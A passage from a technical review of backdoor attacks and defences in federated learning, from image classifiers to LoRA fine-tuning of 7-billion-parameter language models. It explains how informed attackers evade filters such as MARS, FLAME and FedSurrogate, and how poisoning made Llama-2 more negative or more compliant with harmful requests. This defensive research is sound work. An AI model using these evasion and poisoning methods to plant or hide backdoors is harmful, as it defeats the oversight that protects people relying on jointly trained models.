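| Cosine | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Wasserstein | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

Only the Wasserstein distance places the two backdoored models closest together. When the team replaced it with Euclidean distance in the CerP test, MARS caught 35% of the attackers and rejected 51% of the honest clients.

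MARS sorts the clients into two groups. If the groups' average lists are less than 0.03 apart, it accepts every client. Otherwise it accepts only the group with the lower scores. In the three CIFAR-10 trials, it caught every attacker and rejected no honest client, and it did equally well against 3DFed when the data were much more skewed. Any threshold between 0.03 and 1 would have worked against 3DFed. But at 0.02, MARS rejected 8% of honest clients in training without attackers. The default is therefore at the bottom of the safe range, and other data or networks may need a different value.

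Because MARS relies on low scores instead of a majority, it can in principle work when most clients are malicious. When 95% of clients were attackers, leaving only about one honest client in each round, it still made no errors, and accuracy was 83.0%.

The theorem doesn't fully justify this use of it. The product of the earlier layers' constants is the same for all neurons in one layer of one model, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking. But MARS compares different clients' models, and the product can differ between them. A neuron with a modest score may still react strongly to the trigger if the layers before it magnify the difference more.

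### When an attacker has the lower scores

Accepting the lower-scoring group is safe only if backdoor training raises the scores. Wan and colleagues report two tests in which it didn't.

In one trial, the attackers changed only the final, fully connected layer of ResNet-18. MARS normally skips this layer to save time, and it rejected every honest client and accepted every attacker. This was probably because ordinary training had raised the scores of the honest clients' convolutional layers, while the scores of the attackers' had not changed. The backdoor failed even without a defence, but accuracy was 82.7% instead of 85.3%. A version of MARS that scores all layers caught the attackers but also rejected a quarter of the honest clients.

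In the other test, the attackers knew about MARS and trained their models with a penalty on high scores. Weak penalties made no difference. When the penalty was five times the strongest of these, the attackers' scores fell below those of honest clients, and MARS rejected 97.5% of the honest clients. Doubling that penalty raised the figure to 99.4%. In both cases the model had 10% accuracy and 100% attack success, as it would if it put every picture in the target class. The attackers had destroyed the model instead of hiding a backdoor in it, and a server would notice the damage.

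Wan and colleagues repaired the defence by accepting the larger group instead of the one with lower scores. The repaired version stopped the attack at all five penalty strengths they tried and rejected no honest clients. But it assumes that most clients are honest, so it loses the original defence's claimed protection against a majority of attackers. With 19 attackers in a round of 20 clients, the larger group would be the attackers. Whoever runs the server has to choose one of the two rules without knowing which kind of attack to expect.

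The repair also works only if the attackers' scores remain different from the honest ones. None of the five penalties fell in the range where the attackers' scores change from higher than honest ones to lower, so the tests don't show what happens when the two overlap. Keeping only the top 5% of scores assumes that a backdoor produces a few prominent neurons. Xu, Liu and colleagues found such neurons after 12 common attacks, but their own attack spreads the backdoor through the network instead.

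### Layers on which clients disagree

*FedSurrogate*, by Abacha, Teo and colleagues, uses layers both to find attackers and to choose which parts of their models to replace. In each round, the server measures how far the $N$ clients' updates to layer $\ell$ point in different directions:

$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos\left(\Delta_i^\ell, \Delta_j^\ell\right)\right)$$

This value is 0 if all the updates point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The server treats the five layers with the highest values as critical.

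Clients may disagree strongly on a layer for reasons unrelated to an attack. In a round with 16 honest clients and four attackers, 120 of the 190 pairs consist of two honest clients. Suppose that, in the layer with the backdoor, the distance is 0.5 between honest clients, 1.0 between an attacker and an honest client, and 0.2 between attackers. The average over all pairs is then 0.66. A layer without a backdoor would rank higher if non-IID data put every pair at a distance of 0.8. Layer substitution on the same models would show whether the five selected layers are the ones that carry the backdoor.

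The server next clusters the clients by their updates to these five layers. As in FLAME, it trusts only the largest group, so the suspects can include several honest clients. A second stage therefore looks for attackers among the trusted clients and for honest clients among the suspects.

In the final stage, the server repairs the model of each client $f$ that is still under suspicion. It finds the most similar trusted client, $d$, and copies only the critical layers $L^*$ from that client's model:

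$$\tilde{w}_f^{\,\ell} = \begin{cases} w_d^\ell & \text{if } \ell \in L^* \\ w_f^\ell & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The repaired model has a weight of 0.3 in the average, compared with 1 for a trusted client and 0.7 for a rescued suspect. An honest client that the server flags by mistake therefore keeps some influence, but loses its own version of the layers on which clients disagree most. If the client has unusual data, those layers may contain what only it has learned.

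Abacha and colleagues tested the defence with four attackers among 20 clients on non-IID data. The table averages accuracy and attack success over three attacks: one in which every attacker uses the full trigger, one in which each uses only part of it, and Neurotoxin.

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, FedSurrogate | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, FedSurrogate | False-positive rate |
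|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 1.1–1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.1% | 88.8% | 97.1% | 0.2% | 1.1–1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 87.7% | 81.9% | 1.8% | 5.2–9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 66.7% | 76.6% | 0.2% | 2.3–7.9% |

With FedSurrogate, no attack succeeded more than 2.1% of the time, and the server caught at least 98.8% of attackers. FLAME also stopped the attacks on CIFAR-10, but it flagged 32% of honest clients, and accuracy was 4.4 points lower than with FedSurrogate. Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, an older defence called FoolsGold caught more attackers than FedSurrogate (99.8% versus 98.8%) and had a lower false-positive rate (1.0% versus 7.9%), although the paper claims that FedSurrogate had the lowest rate in every setting.

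FedSurrogate assumes that most clients are honest, but on CIFAR-10 it failed before attackers made up half of the clients. Attack success stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients attacking, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. Accuracy remained at 84–85%, so ordinary performance checks would not have revealed the failure.

### Which clients get a high alignment score

The second stage depends on an alignment score that the paper describes the wrong way round. The score compares client $j$'s model $w_j$ with the average model $w^*$ in a fixed set of layers:

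$$s_j = \cos\left(w_j - w^*,\; g^*\right)$$

where $g^*$ is the average update. The text says that honest clients score high and attackers low. The algorithm does the opposite: it removes trusted clients with unusually high scores and rescues suspects with low ones. If the text were right, the defence would reject well-behaved clients and let attackers back in.

The formula helps to explain this. All clients start from the same model, so $w_j - w^*$ is the client's update minus the average update. Suppose the average update is (1, 0). A client that sends (0.5, 0.5) differs from it by (−0.5, 0.5) and scores −0.71, while one that sends (2, 0.5) differs by (1, 0.5) and scores 0.89. A high score therefore means that the client has moved further than average in the direction of the average update.

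The results also support the algorithm's version. The server clears suspects whose score, rescaled to between 0 and 1 and averaged over rounds, is below a cut-off. Raising the limit on this cut-off from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced the false-positive rate from 24.7% to 3.7%, while the share of attackers caught stayed at 99.8%. The additional low-scoring clients that the server cleared were therefore almost all honest.

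One reason may be that malicious clients made five passes over their data in each round and honest clients only two, which probably made the attackers' updates larger. The score may have detected the extra training as much as the backdoor. A trial in which both groups make the same number of passes would separate the two explanations.

### Backdoors outside the replaced layers

FedSurrogate leaves a flagged attacker's other layers in the average. With 16 trusted clients and four repaired models, these layers have a combined weight of

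$$\frac{4 \times 0.3}{16 + 4 \times 0.3} \approx 7\%$$

compared with 20% under plain averaging. A backdoor in those layers would be weaker but still present. The 7% is also not a limit on the attackers' effect, because the defence has no clipping step and a long update counts for more than a short one.

Zhuang and colleagues' experiments suggest that some backdoors would extend beyond five layers. They found 17 critical layers in ResNet-18 for a trigger that varied between images, and their attack still worked when they left out 60% of the critical layers. FedSurrogate's main trials used small fixed patches as triggers, which tend to need fewer layers.

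Abacha and colleagues tested three attacks that take layers into account. The attack by Zhuang and colleagues succeeded only 1.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the false-positive rate rose to 16.4% and accuracy fell to 84.7%. The other two, designed with knowledge of the defence, made malicious updates point in nearly the same direction as honest ones. One placed the backdoor only in layers where malicious and honest updates already looked alike, and it succeeded 2.5% of the time. Of the three, this attack comes closest to testing a backdoor outside the replaced layers.

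However, the server detected 99.8% of the attackers in that test, and the published results don't include the attack's success rate without a defence. The attack's low success rate may be due to early detection, the small weight of the remaining layers, or a weak attack. To test the replacement step alone, one could tell the server which clients are malicious, replace the five layers, and vary how many layers the backdoor uses.

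*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* presents FedMAST, a defence that does not rely on one set of layers. It calculates 22 statistics for each update, such as the final layer's share of the total length, and measures how far each is from the round's median. It also scores certain statistics in pairs. Two deviations $z_a$ and $z_b$ have a joint score of $\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$, so two moderate deviations of 3 give 4.2. The idea is that hiding a change in one statistic often changes its partner. Attack success averaged 1.5% over six attacks. The server needs no clean data, but it must recognise each client from round to round.

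### Reversing what seldom-active neurons learned

*FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) edits the shared model after training. Like Fine-Pruning, it looks for neurons that are almost inactive on clean pictures, in this case among those that feed into the first fully connected layer. Because these neurons output almost nothing on clean pictures, the weights attached to them barely affect the model's ordinary answers, whatever their values.

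Pruning would set these weights to zero. FLAIN instead reverses everything they learned during training. If $w_{i,0}$ are the starting weights attached to neuron $i$, $\Delta w_i$ is their total change and $x_i$ is the neuron's average activity on clean data, the new weights are

$$w_i^* = \begin{cases} w_{i,0} - \Delta w_i & \text{if } x_i \leq \lambda \\ w_{i,0} + \Delta w_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

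A weight that started at 0.1 and rose to 0.6 becomes −0.4. The server raises the threshold $\lambda$ in small steps until accuracy on a clean dataset falls by a set amount, at most 3.5 percentage points in the trials.

The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with four attackers among ten clients. The attackers tried to make the model classify images from class 0 as one of three other classes. In the non-IID trials, each attacker used only part of the trigger, so the two halves of the table differ in both data and attack.

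| Data | Target class | No defence | Pruning | FLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 5 | 97.3% | 84.1% | 0.1% |
| IID | 6 | 97.4% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| IID | 7 | 97.1% | 65.3% | 0.3% |
| Non-IID | 5 | 91.9% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Non-IID | 6 | 94.3% | 88.6% | 1.8% |
| Non-IID | 7 | 97.4% | 92.2% | 1.7% |

FLAIN reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 2.6 points on IID data and by 1.7 to 4.8 points on non-IID data.

Reversal and pruning produce very different results even though they look for the same kind of neuron, probably because reversal can succeed without finding every neuron involved. Suppose three neurons each add 5 to the target class's score when the trigger appears, and the server finds two of them. Pruning those two leaves a total of +5, while reversing them gives 5 − 5 − 5 = −5, so the trigger now lowers the target class's score.

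The same effect makes mistakes more harmful. A neuron may have a low average activation because it responds to something rare, such as an unusual kind of lorry. Pruning the neuron removes its evidence for the right answer, but reversal turns that into evidence against the right answer. The clean dataset contains the same number of pictures from each class, which protects whole classes but not rare examples within them.

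The server needs this clean dataset, although 60 pictures per class were enough for CIFAR-10. The server doesn't need access to individual updates, so Ding and colleagues' method is compatible with secure aggregation. Their largest network had six convolutional and three fully connected layers. ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer, and it is an open question whether reversing weights there would work as well.

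### Sharing only some of the layers

A server can also limit what attackers are able to change without scoring anyone. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *FL-PLAS*, divide the network into a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a label. The server averages only the extractors, and each client keeps its own classifier. If $E$ is the shared extractor and $C_k$ is client $k$'s classifier, that client's model is

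$$f_k(x) = C_k(E(x))$$

The idea came from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored version of LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and swapped their classifiers. Whether the feature extractor was clean or backdoored, the trigger always worked with the backdoored classifier and worked 10% of the time, the chance level, with the clean one. The researchers report the same pattern for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

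That is hard to reconcile with the layer tests by Wan and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained into ResNet-18's last layer alone succeeded no more often than chance. Also training one block of convolutional layers raised the success rate to 12%, two blocks to 57% and four to 96%. How the network is divided may matter, since LeNet's classifier contains two of its four layers, but this doesn't explain the disagreement over ResNet-18.

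The main trials of FL-PLAS used 100 clients with strongly skewed data and measured attack success in the honest clients' own models. With 90% of clients malicious, FL-PLAS reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 35% under plain averaging to 5%, and raised accuracy from 65% to 76%. On CIFAR-100, attack success fell from 49% to 1%. The undefended rates are low for so many attackers, so these attacks were not especially strong. When the backdoor targeted rare pictures of aeroplanes, it still succeeded 47% of the time under FL-PLAS, compared with 84% without it.

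The protection depends on where the server divides the network. In a test with MobileNet, a compact image network, sharing 12 layers instead of 11 raised attack success from 11% to 37%, while accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 78.5%. The shared part can evidently carry a backdoor too, because a clean classifier will assign triggered pictures to the target class if the extractor gives them that class's features. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack on the shared extractor in such systems. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) found that existing attacks failed to reach clients' personal models on Fashion-MNIST, whether the clients shared all their layers or only some. Partial sharing may therefore explain only part of the protection, since further training on a client's own clean data can also weaken a backdoor.

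Keeping classifiers private lowers accuracy more in small networks, where they make up a larger part of the model. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 94% with FL-PLAS and 97% with plain averaging. The method also produces no complete shared model, so a hospital that joins later receives only the extractor and needs its own labelled pictures to train a classifier.

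## Re-tests by informed attackers and by other groups

The teams that designed these defences also ran most of the trials described so far. They chose the attacks, data and settings, and most of their attackers did not know which defence the server used. These defences often do much worse against an attacker who knows them, or in experiments by another group.

### An attacker who knows the defence

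Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker who controls at most eight of 20 clients and knows almost everything about the defence and the other clients' updates. A real attacker is unlikely to know this much. They follow cryptographers, who design for the worst case because a system that withstands it should also withstand weaker attackers. The attacker still has to keep main-task accuracy high, since nobody would deploy a model that had visibly failed.

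Their theory describes an attack by one number, its deviation $\delta$. If $\bar{\Delta}_h$ is the average honest update and $\bar{\Delta}_m$ the average malicious one, then

$$\delta = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\bar{\Delta}_h] - \mathbb{E}[\bar{\Delta}_m] \,\right\rVert_2$$

With two weights, an honest average of (1, 0) and a malicious average of (1, 3) give a deviation of 3.

A defence that discards or limits unusual updates works best against large deviations, because they are easy to recognise and a limit removes most of their effect. Such a defence stops the backdoor when the deviation exceeds some threshold $\delta_1$. But the server has to tolerate ordinary differences between honest clients, so an attacker who stays well below $\delta_1$ can evade the defence.

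Fine-tuning, which here means training the averaged model a little more on clean data, works best against small deviations. It moves the weights towards those of a model that has seen only clean data. A small malicious change soon disappears, while a large one takes so much retraining that the model loses what it learned from the clients. Fine-tuning therefore removes backdoors only below some deviation $\delta_2$. Against a server that uses both defences, an attacker needs

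$$\delta_2 \leq \delta \leq \delta_1$$

If the filter stops everything above 5 and fine-tuning removes everything below 3, attacks between 3 and 5 succeed. If fine-tuning instead removes everything below 6, no attack succeeds. Fenaux and colleagues call fine-tuning the hammer and the filter the anvil, and they conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap completely. The theory also predicts that combining two defences of the same kind adds little protection. Pruning and fine-tuning, for example, both remove small changes and leave large ones.

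The argument is informal, and its main weakness is that $\delta$ measures only distance. A change that installs a backdoor can be the same length as one that does nothing. A filter based on distance would miss the malicious shift in the earlier example, because honest clients differ from one another by far more. Whether fine-tuning would undo that shift depends on which weights the attacker changed and how strongly clean pictures affect them. The thresholds $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ therefore vary from attack to attack, and only experiments can show whether a gap remains.

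### Results with and without fine-tuning

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks for 13 defences and describe all 13 defences as broken by at most four malicious clients out of 20, but they ran only seven of the attacks. All seven succeeded on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They counted a defence as broken when attack success exceeded 50%. One malicious client was enough to break whole-update clipping (90.5% attack success), Krum (97.3%) and fine-tuning alone (87.5%). Breaking FLAME took two, and attack success was only 55.6%. With eight malicious clients, attack success was at least 98% against every defence tested.

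The six untested attacks include those against MARS and AlignIns. Fenaux and colleagues reasonably expect them to work, because the targeted defences rest on similar principles to the ones they broke. Running the attack on MARS would be especially useful, because the defence's own adaptive test did not cover attackers whose neuron scores overlap with those of honest clients.

They then added fine-tuning to each of the other six defences. Median of means, one of the six, puts clients into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages for each weight. Multi-Metrics ranks clients by three distance measures and keeps the best 30%.

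| Defence before fine-tuning | Malicious clients needed without fine-tuning | Malicious clients needed with it | Attack success with it | Main-task accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Whole-update clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
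| Median of means, repeated ten times | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

Only three of the six pairs held. All three discard suspicious updates, whereas clipping and median of means only limit their effect. This is possibly because an attacker has to stay close to the honest clients to avoid rejection, but can go up to the limit in every round if the defense only limits updates.

The three successful pairs also weakened the backdoor but probably did not eliminate it. The informed attacker achieved 14–36% attack success, compared with 3–4% in all but one case when eight malicious clients used ordinary published attacks. Results were similar on non-IID CIFAR-10 (13–38%) and on handwritten digits (12–37%).

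The loss of accuracy was considerable, although Fenaux and colleagues describe it as minimal. With eight attackers, main-task accuracy was 84.6% without a defence and 5 to 10 points lower with the three pairs. The filters caused some of this loss. Accuracy was about 80% with Krum or FLAME alone, and adding fine-tuning lowered it by another four or five points. Adding fine-tuning to Multi-Metrics raised accuracy by one point. On non-IID data, the pairs reached only 70–74%. All these figures come from models under attack, so they do not show how much accuracy honest users would lose when nobody attacks.

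The attacks on the pairs were also not designed to survive fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on the pair, because it pushes the deviation as high as the filter allows. This assumes that fine-tuning removes all changes of the same length equally well. A backdoor in weights that clean pictures rarely affect might last longer. Neurotoxin uses such weights. It succeeded only 3–4% of the time against the three pairs, but it was not adapted to their filters, which may have stopped it before fine-tuning began.

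### Removing a backdoor without locating it

The server in these tests fine-tuned the model on 2,000 clean pictures, fewer than the average client held. The procedure adapts an existing method that starts with unusually high learning rates. Those rates often destroyed the weights of federated models, so Fenaux and colleagues limited the size of each training step. The server made 100 passes over the clean pictures and kept the version of the model with the highest accuracy. It could not measure attack success, but in every case they checked, the attack succeeded less than half of the time on the most accurate version.

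This fine-tuning changes any weight whose adjustment improves the model's answers on clean pictures, whether or not that weight is involved in the backdoor. A server can therefore weaken a backdoor substantially without knowing or learning which weights carry it.

Clean pictures make up for not knowing which parameters carry the backdoor, but having them is the most demanding assumption. They have to come from the same distribution as the clients' data, which the server normally cannot see. Fenaux and colleagues suggest getting them from public data, volunteers or a trusted client. A general collection of 2,000 pictures may contain few of the unusual examples that only one or two clients hold, so fine-tuning on it could weaken what the model learned from those clients.

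A smaller clean set may not be enough. Lian and colleagues gave their server 100 clean images, and neither ordinary fine-tuning nor Fine-Pruning removed the backdoors from their CIFAR-10 models. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, reduced average attack success to between 12% and 58%, but lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Their server had a twentieth as much clean data as the one in the other study, used a different fine-tuning procedure and had not filtered the updates first, so one cannot tell from the two studies how many clean images are necessary.

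### The same defence in different experiments

Results for the same defence can differ greatly between papers, as the table shows for AlignIns and FLAME. Four of 20 clients were malicious in every row except the last, which had two malicious clients.

| Defence | Tested by | Data | Attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignIns | Xu and colleagues, its designers | CIFAR-10, non-IID | Three attacks | 1.1–2.7% |
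| AlignIns | *FedSurrogate* | CIFAR-10, non-IID | Average of three attacks | 60.7% |
| AlignIns | *FedSurrogate* | CIFAR-10, IID | Average of three attacks | 0.3% |
| AlignIns | *FedSurrogate* | CIFAR-100, non-IID | Average of three attacks | 0.2% |
| FLAME | Wan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 3DFed | 97.5% |
| FLAME | Wan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, nearly IID | 3DFed | 9.7% (no backdoor) |
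| FLAME | Wan and colleagues | CIFAR-100, non-IID | 3DFed | 1.0% (no backdoor) |
| FLAME | *FedSurrogate* | CIFAR-10, non-IID | Average of three attacks | 1.8% |
| FLAME | Fenaux and colleagues | CIFAR-10, IID | Informed attacker | 55.6% |

Data skew partly explains the disagreement over AlignIns, since AlignIns did well in the *FedSurrogate* tests when the clients had similar data. But it also did well on non-IID CIFAR-100, and its designers' trial used non-IID CIFAR-10 too. The number of clients and the share of attackers cannot explain the disagreement, because both groups used four attackers among 20 clients.

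Attack success, which averaged 60.7%, also varied widely between attacks. It was 87.8% when every attacker used the full trigger, 93.2% under Neurotoxin and 1.0% when each attacker used one piece of the trigger. The third attack was weaker and succeeded only 46% of the time without any defence. AlignIns was no better at recognising the attackers in that case. In all three cases, it flagged about a third of the attackers and about 40% of the honest clients. Under the full-trigger attack, it therefore kept roughly 2.7 attackers and 9.6 honest clients per round, which raised the attackers' share from 20% to 22%.

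Tuning may explain much of the rest, since AlignIns also failed in its original trials when its limits were looser. Limits that suited the original networks and training settings may not have suited the new ones. Running AlignIns with several limits in the later set-up would test this.

FLAME's false-positive rates provide a simpler explanation for its results against 3DFed. When it stopped 3DFed on CIFAR-100, it rejected five of the 16 honest clients, which is consistent with accepting its minimum group of 11 clients, all of them honest. When it failed on CIFAR-10 with more strongly skewed data, it rejected nine of the 16 honest clients (56.25%) and none of the four attackers. The attackers' share therefore rose from 20% of all clients to 36% of the accepted group (four of 11).

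FLAME probably accepted 11 clients in both cases, and the outcome depended on whether the attackers were among them. A modest change in the data or the attack can therefore turn near-perfect protection into none. Skewed data can help or hinder the attacker, depending on the defence. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, breaking FLAME took two malicious clients on IID data and four on non-IID data, while breaking Multi-Metrics took four on IID data and two on non-IID data.

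A smaller share of attackers doesn't always make a backdoor weaker. Lian and colleagues had four malicious clients among 100 and sampled ten clients per round, so there were 0.4 malicious updates per round on average. Attack success under FLAME on CIFAR-10 was 27.7%, compared with 1.8% in the *FedSurrogate* tests, where four attackers took part in every round. Lian and colleagues' attackers made six passes over their data per round and joined after the model was already well trained, and either difference may have helped them.

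*FedSurrogate* and the MARS paper each propose a defence, and in each paper the proposed defence performed best overall. A team has more reason to tune its own method carefully than its competitors' methods. Honest mistakes can also make a defence look bad. Lian and colleagues found that their first program had mishandled batch-normalisation statistics, which are running averages that a network stores alongside its weights. The error broke every defended run on CIFAR-10, so they corrected the program and repeated those runs.

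### Experiments that change two things at once

Lian and colleagues also show how researchers across a whole line of work can misread their results when they change two factors at once. A distributed backdoor attack gives each malicious client one piece of a trigger. The original study compared four attackers who each had one piece with a single attacker who had the whole trigger, and it attributed the stronger backdoor to splitting the trigger. But the split attack also had four times as many attackers. None of the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed compared split and whole triggers using the same attackers.

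They made that comparison in 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised attack success with every random seed, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed attack success by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally.

They also repeated a version of the original experiment. After 100 further rounds without attackers, the four attackers with pieces of the trigger retained 8.5 points more attack success than a single attacker who had contributed once, in line with the original finding. But four attackers with the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more, and a single attacker who contributed four times came within 6.1 points of them, so the advantage came mainly from the number of malicious updates.

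Tuning could also distort the comparison. Lian and colleagues had chosen the attackers' amount of training to suit the whole trigger. With that amount, the split trigger trailed by up to 56 points on small networks, but with more training it matched or slightly exceeded the whole trigger. The position of the pieces also mattered. On CIFAR-10, splitting the trigger lowered attack success after 100 clean rounds by 9.6 points when the pieces were close together and raised it by 16.6 points when they were in the corners of the image.

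Comparing defences across papers has the same problem on a larger scale, because the studies differ in attack, network, amount of training and tuning at once. The papers often give too little detail to separate the effects of these factors. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that use the distributed attack as a standard test. Four do not report how many clients carried it out, and eight do not report whether those clients joined every round or only when sampled.

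In several of their set-ups, the backdoor either took hold or failed completely depending on the random seed, so an average success rate of 50% may not match any actual run. They recommend reporting the result for each seed. However, they used only five seeds per setting, and even if all five agree in direction, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625.

### Low-rank fine-tuning of language models

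Almost all the evidence so far comes from small image classifiers. Organisations that train a language model together usually start from a finished model and use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed. For each chosen weight matrix $W$, LoRA learns two thin matrices whose product is the change:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, so together they contain only 262,144 trainable numbers.

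Clients send only these small matrices, but the defender's search is no easier than in an image model. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,777,216 trainable parameters for Llama-2-7B at rank 32. That is about 0.25% of the model, but about 1.5 times as many parameters as in ResNet-18.

Individual LoRA parameters are also harder to compare between clients. For example, if $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, one client could send $A = 1$ and $B = 1$ while another sends $A = -1$ and $B = -1$. Both have made the same change to the model, since $BA = 1$, but they would disagree completely in a vote on signs. Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately gives zero for both, so the change disappears. Exact opposites are unlikely because clients start each round from the same matrices, but there is less reason to expect defences that compare single weights to work with LoRA.

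Chen and colleagues tested two whole-update filters, FLAME and FreqFed, on three language models with about 7 billion parameters. FreqFed filters out updates with unusual frequency patterns. Up to four of the ten clients were malicious, and the clients' data was non-IID. For backdoors that made Llama-2's answers negative in tone, attack success averaged 68% without a defence, 74% with FLAME and 72% with FreqFed.

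The paper attributes this to malicious updates resembling one another more than honest ones do. That similarity could defeat FLAME in the same way as before. With ten clients, FLAME must accept at least six, and if the four attackers are the most similar, the densest group of six may consist of them and two honest clients. FedGraph instead links clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, describes each client by its position in the resulting network and rejects outliers. It reduced attack success on the negative-tone task to 0%.

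Attackers who know about the defence may no longer resemble one another. The 3DFed attackers in Wan and colleagues' image experiment were less similar to one another than many honest clients were. Chen and colleagues' attackers followed published methods for poisoning data and did not try to differ from one another.

Their tests on harmful requests also provide little evidence about backdoors, because undefended Llama-2 complied 43–57% of the time with a trigger and 40–47% without one. The model had mostly become more willing to comply in general, so a lower compliance rate under FedGraph is not clear evidence that it removed a backdoor.

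Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) obtained a better result for FreqFed in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. They assumed that every client is honest but that some have unknowingly collected poisoned examples, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA on question-answering data split evenly among ten clients. Krum and FreqFed kept attack success near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but both failed once most clients did. The two studies of FreqFed differ in data skew, task, rank and the attackers' control over training, so their disagreement is as hard to interpret as the one over AlignIns.

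When poisoned data are spread across all the clients, a filter has no clean majority to compare them with. Attack success was 93–99.5% when 10% of all training examples were poisoned, and still above 70% when only 2% were.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how visible the backdoor was during training. They took the difference between the average updates of affected and clean clients, which is the same difference whose length Fenaux and colleagues call the deviation, and used its direction $\hat{v}$ as an estimate of the backdoor's direction. They then split the combined update $\Delta$ into the part along $\hat{v}$, written $\Delta_{\parallel}$, and the remainder, $\Delta_{\perp}$:

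$$\mathrm{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\parallel} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{\perp} \rVert^2}$$

A combined update with a length of 3 along $\hat{v}$ and 4 perpendicular to it has a ratio of 9/16. The ratio rose quickly in early rounds and peaked. It then declined because a model that has learned the backdoor makes few errors on poisoned examples and stops changing in response to them. A server that starts inspecting updates late in training may therefore find little trace of a fully working backdoor. Only a researcher can calculate the ratio, since it requires knowing which clients have poisoned data.

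In response, *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) filters training examples instead of updates. Each client looks for examples that would change the model in unusual ways, and the server combines summaries from all clients to improve the search. The method found 92–100% of poisoned examples and reduced attack success almost to zero. It relies on clients to clean their own data, so it doesn't protect against a malicious client, and the paper suggests combining it with a filter on updates.

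There is less evidence that neuron-level defences work on newer architectures. Wan and colleagues tested MARS on film reviews with an LSTM, an older type of language network. MARS reduced attack success from 100% to 57.9%, close to the 56.9% they measured without an attack. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer, an image model with an architecture similar to that of current language models, on CIFAR-10. MARS detected every attacker in the rounds they report, and accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 98.1% without an attack. This attack may have been easy to detect, because it reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 24.8% in the first round.

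Neither test used LoRA, as far as the paper describes. MARS scores a neuron by the size of its weights, and under LoRA most of those weights are fixed and identical for every client. Scores for the combined weights might therefore be nearly the same for honest and malicious clients. Scoring only the change $BA$ could solve this, but that would need testing.

FoundationFL was the only defence in these LoRA experiments that can work weight by weight. It adds synthetic updates to the clients' updates and then applies a rule such as the median. In the tests by Zhao, Hu and Liu, attack success under FoundationFL rose with the share of affected clients, as it did without a defence. None of these studies tested MARS, AlignIns or FedSurrogate on LoRA updates, or swapped individual LoRA matrices between clean and backdoored models to see which carry the backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues have not tested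 filtering followed by fine-tuning on text. Lian and colleagues list split text triggers in federated language models as an open problem.
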